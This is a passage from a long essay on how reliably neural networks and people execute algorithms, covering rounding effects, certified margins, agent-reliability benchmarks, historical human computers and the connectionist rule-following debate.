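A guarantee holds only for the calculation that someone checked. A server usually processes several requests together, and the size of this batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The order affects the sum because computers round after each addition. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 both times. Adding the 4s first gives 1,010. If two tokens have almost the same score, the same prompt can therefore produce different answers on a busy server and a quiet one, even with greedy decoding.

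Mohsenvand deals with this by measuring margins. A view's margin is the difference between the right token's score and the next highest. If rounding changes no score by more than τ, a margin above 2τ is safe, because the right token's score can fall by τ and another token's score can rise by τ without overtaking it. The smallest margin was 3.02, so the model tolerates changes of less than 1.51. In random batches of up to 32 views, no score moved by more than 1.09. Coarser rounding can do much more damage. Storing an earlier version of the model with 4 bits per weight changed some margins from 9.4 to −8.9. Lewandowski and colleagues tested for exact matches and don't report margins, so it's unclear how much variation their proof tolerates.

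Random sampling would void both guarantees. At temperature 1, a logit lead of 3.02 makes the right token about 20 times as likely as its closest rival, so the certified model would get that view wrong nearly 5% of the time, although it never does with greedy decoding.

The network must also stay within the checked set. One extra sentence in the Llama prompt would create 1,857 new contexts that nobody has tested. *Spec2Weights* includes a shortest-path network that is exact only for distances below 4,096 and only with at least 32-bit arithmetic. Outside these limits, it gives wrong answers without warning. An ordinary program around the network can enforce such limits. Mohsenvand's does so by checking at every step that the view is in the table.

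### What exact execution leaves open

Even a perfect run only does what the algorithm prescribes. Mohsenvand proves that if a system combining several certified calculations gives a wrong answer, the cause must be a wrong table, a wrong input to a calculation, or a wrong way of combining the results. The certificate rules out only the first, and the other two matter in practice. A conversational version of the model that sends its arithmetic to the grid set up about 7% of word problems incorrectly. On 1,069 school problems that the developer had not used before, it scored lower than the original model (49.1% against 54.9%) because the extra training had weakened its reasoning.

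The specification can be wrong as well. If a driver wants the fastest route but the specification asks for the shortest, a network that executes Bellman-Ford perfectly will return the shortest. The specification may also be right but the algorithm unsuitable. A common way to make change is to keep taking the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, this gives 4 + 1 + 1 for a total of 6, although 3 + 3 uses fewer coins. A network that followed the method exactly would make this mistake every time.

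Some tasks have no algorithm. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. A model that simulates a universal machine exactly will run forever if the simulated program does, and its accuracy does not make this predictable. Other tasks, such as deciding whether a grieving passenger deserves an exception to the refund rules, lack an algorithm because nobody can state precisely what a right answer is.

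### Agents with written procedures

Customer service is a useful test of these limits because agents have explicit rules to follow. The 2024 benchmark τ-bench gives a language model a written policy for an airline or a shop, tools for changing orders, and a simulated customer. Its pass^k score is the share of tasks that the model completes in all k attempts. If the model completes task i with probability pᵢ, this score is the average of pᵢᵏ over all tasks.

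GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but fewer than 25% in all eight of eight attempts. If the agent had the same 61% chance of success on every task, it would complete only 2% of them eight times in a row, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and erratic on others. Removing all randomness would make the two scores equal, but the agent could then fail the same tasks every time.

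Faithful execution would prevent an agent that knows the relevant facts from breaking a rule, for example by giving a refund after the deadline. It wouldn't help an agent that misunderstood which order the customer meant. SOPBench, a 2025 benchmark, concentrates on failures to follow rules. Its procedures are written in both plain language and code, so a program can determine whether the agent made the required checks before acting. Several strong models of that year passed only 30% to 50% of the tests. Faithful execution would fix many of these failures, but a company with its procedure in code could also run that code and use the model only to interpret the customer's request.

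*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures consistency between runs separately from robustness to changes such as rewording. Across 14 models, it found that large gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Exact execution would make an agent's actions consistent once it had the input. But if a customer rewords a request, the agent still has to extract the same input from different words, and a proof that the later steps are correct doesn't cover that extraction.

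## How people follow algorithms, and the connectionist account

People are the usual standard for judging how well a machine follows a procedure, but "human-like reliability" can mean the reliability of one person or of an organized group, which are very different. A person working alone makes a mistake every few dozen or few hundred steps, while an office with forms and people to check the work can publish whole volumes of figures with hardly any mistakes, even if most of its workers know little mathematics.

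### How often people make mistakes

Some of the best measurements come from spreadsheets. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, puts the error rate for simple but non-trivial actions, such as calculating or writing a line of code, at 1% to 5%. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people built spreadsheets alone and got an average of 3.9% of the cells wrong. For mechanical actions such as typing, Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, gives a range of 0.2% to 0.5%. If errors are independent and people don't correct them, the horizon formula gives:

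| Action | Error rate | Steps at which half of all runs contain an error |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, or pointing to a cell | 0.2% | 346 |
| | 0.5% | 138 |
| Writing a formula | 2% | 34 |
| | 5% | 14 |

Consistent with this, auditors who spent several days on each of 85 spreadsheets that organizations were using found errors in 94% of them.

Many of these errors are mistakes of logic or omission rather than execution. In one experiment, 45% of the errors were faulty logic, 31% were omissions, and 23% were mechanical, such as pointing to the wrong cell. In another, the mechanical share was 3%. If those shares applied to the average error rate of 3.9%, mechanical errors would affect between 0.1% and 0.9% of cells. GPT-5 made roughly one error in 9,750 additions on the running-sum task, so by that standard it was already more accurate in 2025 than people usually are, though the figures come from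 different tasks.

Under stress, novices make about twice as many errors as experienced workers, but the error rate hardly falls after about the first six months of experience.

People are also worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, inspectors found an average of 60% of the errors in a spreadsheet. If their misses were independent, two inspectors with that success rate would together miss 16% of the errors, but in practice they would probably miss more because some errors are hard for everyone to find. In one study of experienced developers, three of the 14 errors were found by fewer than 10% of participants.

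### Pupils who follow the wrong procedure

Ben-Zeev uses the sum 63 − 29 to illustrate a common "bug", which is to take the smaller digit from the larger one in every column. A pupil with this bug calculates 9 − 3 = 6 and 6 − 2 = 4, and writes 46 instead of 34. The pupil is probably following a faulty rule rather than being careless, and would get 68 − 25 right because no column requires borrowing.

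In *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, VanLehn describes bugs as small, local misconceptions that cause systematic errors. Brown and VanLehn catalogued them by using diagnostic programs on thousands of students. To separate bugs from random slips, *Repair Theory* requires that a bug reproduce a student's answers to an entire test, which slips would almost never do. The theory holds that when students reach a step they don't know how to do, they invent a way past it. Bugs are common but not dominant. In *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics*, Feldman, Cho and colleagues (2018) found clear systematic mistakes in 13% of answers from about 300 students.

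A pupil with a bug may be executing the wrong procedure perfectly. Working on paper and taking extra care won't help, but a lesson on borrowing might. VanLehn argues in *Arithmetic procedures are induced from examples* that pupils learn the procedure mainly from examples rather than from the teacher's explanation. If so, they can go wrong in the same way as a network whose training data left out an important case.

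### Rooms full of human computers

People worked as "computers" long before the word meant a machine. In the 1790s, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony split the calculation of a large set of mathematical tables into additions and subtractions. According to *The Human Computer and the Birth of the Information Age* (Grier, 2001), he hired about eighty people to do this arithmetic, mostly former servants of the aristocracy who knew only basic arithmetic.

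Prony had at least two people calculate every number separately to catch errors, but this check fails when they make the same mistake. Dionysius Lardner's 1834 article *The calculating engine* reports that Prony often received the same wrong number from three or more people who had worked independently. In another case, two human computers agreed on a wrong position for the star χ Cephei. The astronomer Francis Baily suspected an error, repeated the calculation, and at first got the same wrong result.

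Lardner was promoting Charles Babbage's plan for a calculating machine, so he had a reason to make people look unreliable. *Automatic Computation*, a study of Babbage's work, notes the "evident glee" with which he announced more than 3,700 acknowledged errors in 40 volumes of tables. But professional table makers reached the same conclusion about duplicate calculation. Grier (2017) explained on a mailing list for historians that by 1870 the best offices no longer relied on it and instead checked each result by a different method, most often the method of differences.

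To see how this works, take a table of squares in which someone has written 26 instead of 25:

| Number | Square as written | Increase | Change in the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 26 | 10 | 3 |
| 6 | 36 | 10 | 0 |
| 7 | 49 | 13 | 3 |

In a correct table of squares, the last column, which lists the second differences, always contains 2. If the sequence 3, 0, 3 appears there, it shows that an entry is wrong and where that entry is. The checker never squares a number, so can't repeat a mistake made in the squaring. Copies of a language model can make the same error, so voting among them has the weakness that Prony found.

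Lardner also looked at what kinds of mistakes survived. A comparison with an independent French manuscript had revealed 19 errors in Michael Taylor's logarithm tables of 1792, and 18 of them came from carrying. In 11 cases a carry was missing, and in 7 there was one too many. Leaving out errors passed on from an earlier entry, Lardner counted six of each kind, though one of these twelve was probably passed on too, since it is the cotangent of an angle whose tangent is wrong by the same amount. He found it curious that people forgot a digit from a moment earlier (the state) more often than an addition table they had learned as children (the step rule). The sample is small, and it includes only errors that had escaped earlier checks.

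Computing offices dealt with this problem by writing the state on paper. A planner listed the steps down the left side of a sheet, and the human computers filled in a column for each starting value. Grier found that these workers rarely had to make a decision.

The Mathematical Tables Project took this furthest. It began in New York in 1938 as a work programme for the unemployed and had nearly 450 human computers at its peak, as Rankin recounts in *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project*. Most had no training in negative numbers, so Gertrude Blanch, the mathematician who planned the work, had them write positive numbers in black and negative ones in red. Signs on the wall gave the rules: black and black make black, red and red make red, and a mixed pair goes to the subtraction team. Blanch also designed calculations that checked themselves, and a separate group looked for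 errors. *The Mathematical Tables Project*, a short history by the US National Security Agency, reports that readers found few errors, if any, in the published tables. This is praise rather than a measured error rate, but it describes far fewer mistakes than one every few hundred steps.

### The challenge to connectionism

Connectionists explain thought as the activity of networks of simple units with learned connection strengths. These networks recognize patterns well and tolerate noise, but critics asked how a mind made of them could follow exact rules at all.

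Fodor and Pylyshyn based their 1988 critique on systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. If thoughts are structures of symbols, this is expected, because the same parts and rule of combination produce both thoughts. A network could learn either one without the other, so connectionism alone doesn't explain why such abilities go together in people. A network might implement a system of symbols, as a silicon chip does, but then the symbols would explain the thinking and the network would only be the hardware.

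In 1998 Gary Marcus trained a standard network to copy even binary numbers, such as 0010, 0100 and 1010. When given 1111, it answered 1110, whereas a person who had seen the same examples would expect 1111. The last digit had always been 0 in training, so the last output unit had learned to produce 0. Each output unit had its own weights, so the last one couldn't use what the others had learned about copying. Marcus concluded that the mind must have something like variables, which let a rule apply to any value. His argument is strong against that network design, but a network that uses the same weights for every digit, as the Neural GPU does, could pass the test.

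Hadley (1990), in *Connectionism, Rule Following, and Symbolic Manipulation*, argued that people can follow a rule with an unfamiliar structure as soon as they hear it, while connectionists normally put a rule into a network by adjusting its connections over many examples. Hadley concluded that people have a general mechanism for interpreting rules, and developed the argument further in a 1993 paper. John McCarthy (1987) had raised the same difficulty. A person who learns how to pronounce q in Chinese names can use the fact immediately when reading aloud, and McCarthy thought it clear that this doesn't happen by instantly adjusting thousands of synapses.

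The objection depends on the distinction between a rule built into a system and a rule the system stores as data. *Representations without Rules, Connectionism and the Syntactic Argument* illustrates this with an ordinary Turing machine, which follows a table of instructions that isn't written on its tape. The tape holds only the data. Someone skilled at addition could similarly have the rule for carrying built into the connections, but a person following a rule they heard a moment ago must hold the rule itself as data.

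Any connectionist answer therefore has to cover both novel rules, such as "add in the usual way, but write 0 whenever a column's total is 7", and long calculations, such as adding two 100-digit numbers.

### Pencil, paper and a rule interpreter

In 1986 Rumelhart, Smolensky, McClelland and Hinton proposed in *Schemata and Sequential Thought* that exact reasoning comes from a pattern-matching mind working on external symbols. On their account, a network settles into a stable pattern within a few tenths of a second of receiving an input. The same units can hold only one pattern at a time, so anything that takes several seconds requires a series of patterns. Each pattern can include an action that changes the world, and the changed world is the next input. They built a network that plays tic-tac-toe this way.

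Column addition on paper fits the description well. A person sees 6 and 7, writes 3 and a small 1, and then sees the changed page. Every step is a familiar pattern, and the page stores the state, much as a chain of thought does for a language model. A second network that predicts the results of actions can replace the page, so someone might do a short sum by imagining the figures. Alan Turing had expressed a similar idea in 1948, when he wrote that a person with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine.

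This account can explain the long calculation. It predicts that people will need paper and that their mistakes will mostly involve whatever they keep in their heads, which matches the carrying errors in Taylor's tables. The novel rule is harder to explain. People have been trained to write 7 when the total is 7, and something has to override that response. A written reminder would help, as Blanch's signs did, but reading a sign and acting on it is the ability Hadley wanted explained.

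Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, observes that sciences, legal systems and organizations put their knowledge into sentences so that different people, including novices, can apply it reliably. He proposes that people use such knowledge through a conscious rule interpreter, which works through stated rules one at a time. A separate intuitive processor handles skills learned through practice, and both are connectionist networks. The interpreter holds a rule as a pattern of activity, so a new sentence can immediately change what the interpreter does without changing the connections that process sentences.

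Smolensky's theory explains in outline how people follow a new rule, and it predicts that they will do so slowly at first. For long calculations, it adds little to the earlier account, because the interpreter still needs somewhere to store its current position and its carries. The theory's main weakness in 1988 was that nobody had built such an interpreter. Fodor and Pylyshyn could also reply that a network that interprets sentences implements a symbol system, as they had said it would have to.

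Hybrid theories accept both kinds of processing. *Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing* (McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky) describes RuleNet, a network that learned rules for manipulating strings of symbols. During training, the researchers repeatedly extracted explicit rules from the network and inserted them back into it, and it then learned and generalized better than other networks. RuleNet learned its rules from examples, so it doesn't reproduce Hadley's case, but a person could in principle insert a stated rule in the same way.

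ACT-R, a theory developed by the psychologist John Anderson, covers both cases more directly. New instructions enter memory as facts, general-purpose rules interpret them, and practice turns the instructions into specialized rules. Numerical activation levels determine which fact a person retrieves, so a long calculation goes wrong when the wrong fact is the most active. The theory gets these results by assuming a built-in interpreter, which connectionists hoped to explain.

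### Competence, performance and Kripke's puzzle

Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with limited memory and attention. Psychologists can therefore say that a person knows how to add but still gets a 50-digit sum wrong. Smolensky applies the distinction to connectionist networks. His networks satisfy many soft constraints at once, and hard rules describe what they would do under ideal conditions. For example, one network that answers questions about electrical circuits obeys Ohm's law exactly when it has a well-posed problem and unlimited time to settle. With less time, its answers only approximate the law.

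Observers can apply this distinction inconsistently, blaming attention when a person drops a carry but deciding that a network that makes the same mistake never learned to add. A fairer test for both is to supply the missing resource and see whether the errors disappear. Paper helps a person who forgets carries but doesn't help the pupil with the subtraction bug. Language models that could add no more than six numbers in one turn did far better when they wrote out their steps, which suggests a performance limit. The Neural GPU usually failed on long carries even though it had enough steps to propagate them, so its problem seems to be competence.

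In 1982, Saul Kripke drew a puzzle from Wittgenstein about whether there is any fact of the matter about competence. Suppose a person has only added numbers below 57. Define "quaddition" as a rule that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Every answer the person has given fits both rules, but for 68 + 57, addition gives 125 and quaddition gives 5. No finite record of behaviour shows which rule the person was following, and a longer record only moves the point at which the two rules could diverge.

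A natural reply is that the person is disposed to answer 125. Kripke objects that people can also be disposed to make mistakes. Someone who tends to forget carries is disposed to get certain sums wrong, so the disposition can't determine which answers are right. Dispositions also don't cover every sum, because some pairs of numbers are too long to read in a lifetime.

Part of this puzzle has a practical solution. An observer who could see how the person adds would find a procedure that works column by column and never tests for 57. Researchers can inspect networks in the same way. This doesn't answer Kripke's objection, because any physical adder fails on long enough numbers, and calling that a failure already assumes which rule it was meant to follow. But a network's designer can state the intended rule in advance. A proof that covers every step then shows that the network matches that rule,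 regardless of what made the rule the right choice.

### SCAN and the comparison with people

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested systematicity experimentally in 2018. Their SCAN dataset pairs about 20,000 simple commands with the actions they call for, such as "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP. Recurrent networks trained on a random 80% of the commands got 99.8% of the rest right. They then trained networks on "jump" only by itself and on the other verbs in all their combinations. The best network got about 1% of the commands that combined "jump" with other words right. When the training commands required at most 22 actions and the test commands required more, the best score was about 21%.

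In 2023, they tested both people and a new training method. Twenty-five adults learned an invented language from 14 examples. If "dax" means a red circle, "dax fep" means three red circles, and "lug" means a blue circle, then "lug fep" should mean three blue circles. On new instructions, 80.7% of the participants' answers matched the language's rules. When the correct answer was longer than any they had studied, 72.5% did.

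Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on 100,000 puzzles of this kind, each with its own randomly generated grammar. The words changed meaning from puzzle to puzzle, so the network couldn't rely on memorizing them and had to learn to infer the rules from the examples it was given. It scored 82.4% on the test that people took. A network trained with the same method got over 99% of the "jump" commands in SCAN right, though it failed when the answers were longer than in training.

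The network's close match with people is less striking because Lake and Baroni had mixed human-like errors into its training answers. Woydt and colleagues replied in 2025 that the method works only under a very narrow definition of the task, and that no network has yet learned human-like systematicity. Defenders of Fodor and Pylyshyn can add that the network became systematic after special training, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why people are systematic without it. That objection has some force, but the adults in the study had also spent decades combining words. The result still refutes the stronger claim that a standard network can't behave systematically without built-in symbols.

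Writing out the steps helps here too. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues prompted a language model to split each long SCAN command into shorter ones and solve them in order. With 14 examples in the prompt, the model solved more than 99% of the long commands, compared with 16% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

### Newly stated rules in language models

SCAN and its successor supply examples, whereas Hadley's challenge concerns rules that someone simply states. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow such rules, using invented languages. They described each language in plain English, gave no examples, and chose rules that conflict with common patterns in ordinary text. They collected 50 responses per rule from each of five set-ups, including GPT-4o, two modes of Qwen and a Llama model that had no training in following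 instructions. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it. Some responses matched a complicated translation key exactly, while others were far off. The models were well behind the best of 2026, so these results are better evidence of whether networks can follow stated rules than of how reliably current ones do.

Lewandowski and colleagues provide a more exact case. Their Llama 4 model correctly applied all 1,857 rules in its prompt, although an automated search had tuned the wording. In both studies the weights stayed fixed, and the rules entered the network as text and changed its activity, roughly as Smolensky had proposed for the conscious rule interpreter. Hadley was therefore right that following a new rule requires a general mechanism, but a network can acquire that mechanism through training. Whether the brain acquires it in a similar way remains open. Language models learn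 from far more text than any child hears, and much of that text consists of instructions.

### What comes from the mind, and what from paper, practice and checking

Some rough arithmetic shows how much each part contributes. Suppose a person adds two 100-digit numbers on paper and makes a slip in 0.5% of the columns, the upper end of Panko's range for mechanical actions. Panko also estimates that people detect 85% to 99% of slips, so assume that each check finds 90% of them, independently of the others:

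| Conditions | Sums with an error |
|---|---|
| On paper, no check | 39% |
| Practice halves the error rate | 22% |
| No extra practice, one check | 5% |
| No extra practice, two independent checks | 0.5% |

Paper matters even more than checking, since hardly anyone could do this sum without paper. Practice makes the smallest difference in the table, but through it people also learn to check their work and to do the single steps quickly. Panko cites a study in which students solved mathematical problems while thinking aloud. They often went back over their work when nothing seemed wrong, and in these routine checks they found errors they had not suspected.

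The mind still does things that a worksheet can't, such as taking in a new instruction at once, recalling that 6 and 7 make 13, and sometimes sensing that a result is wrong. Somebody also has to understand the problem well enough to design the worksheet and choose a check that won't repeat the original mistake. But the people who fill in the worksheet don't need to understand the problem. Lardner reports that the human computers who made the fewest errors in Prony's tables were those who knew nothing beyond addition.
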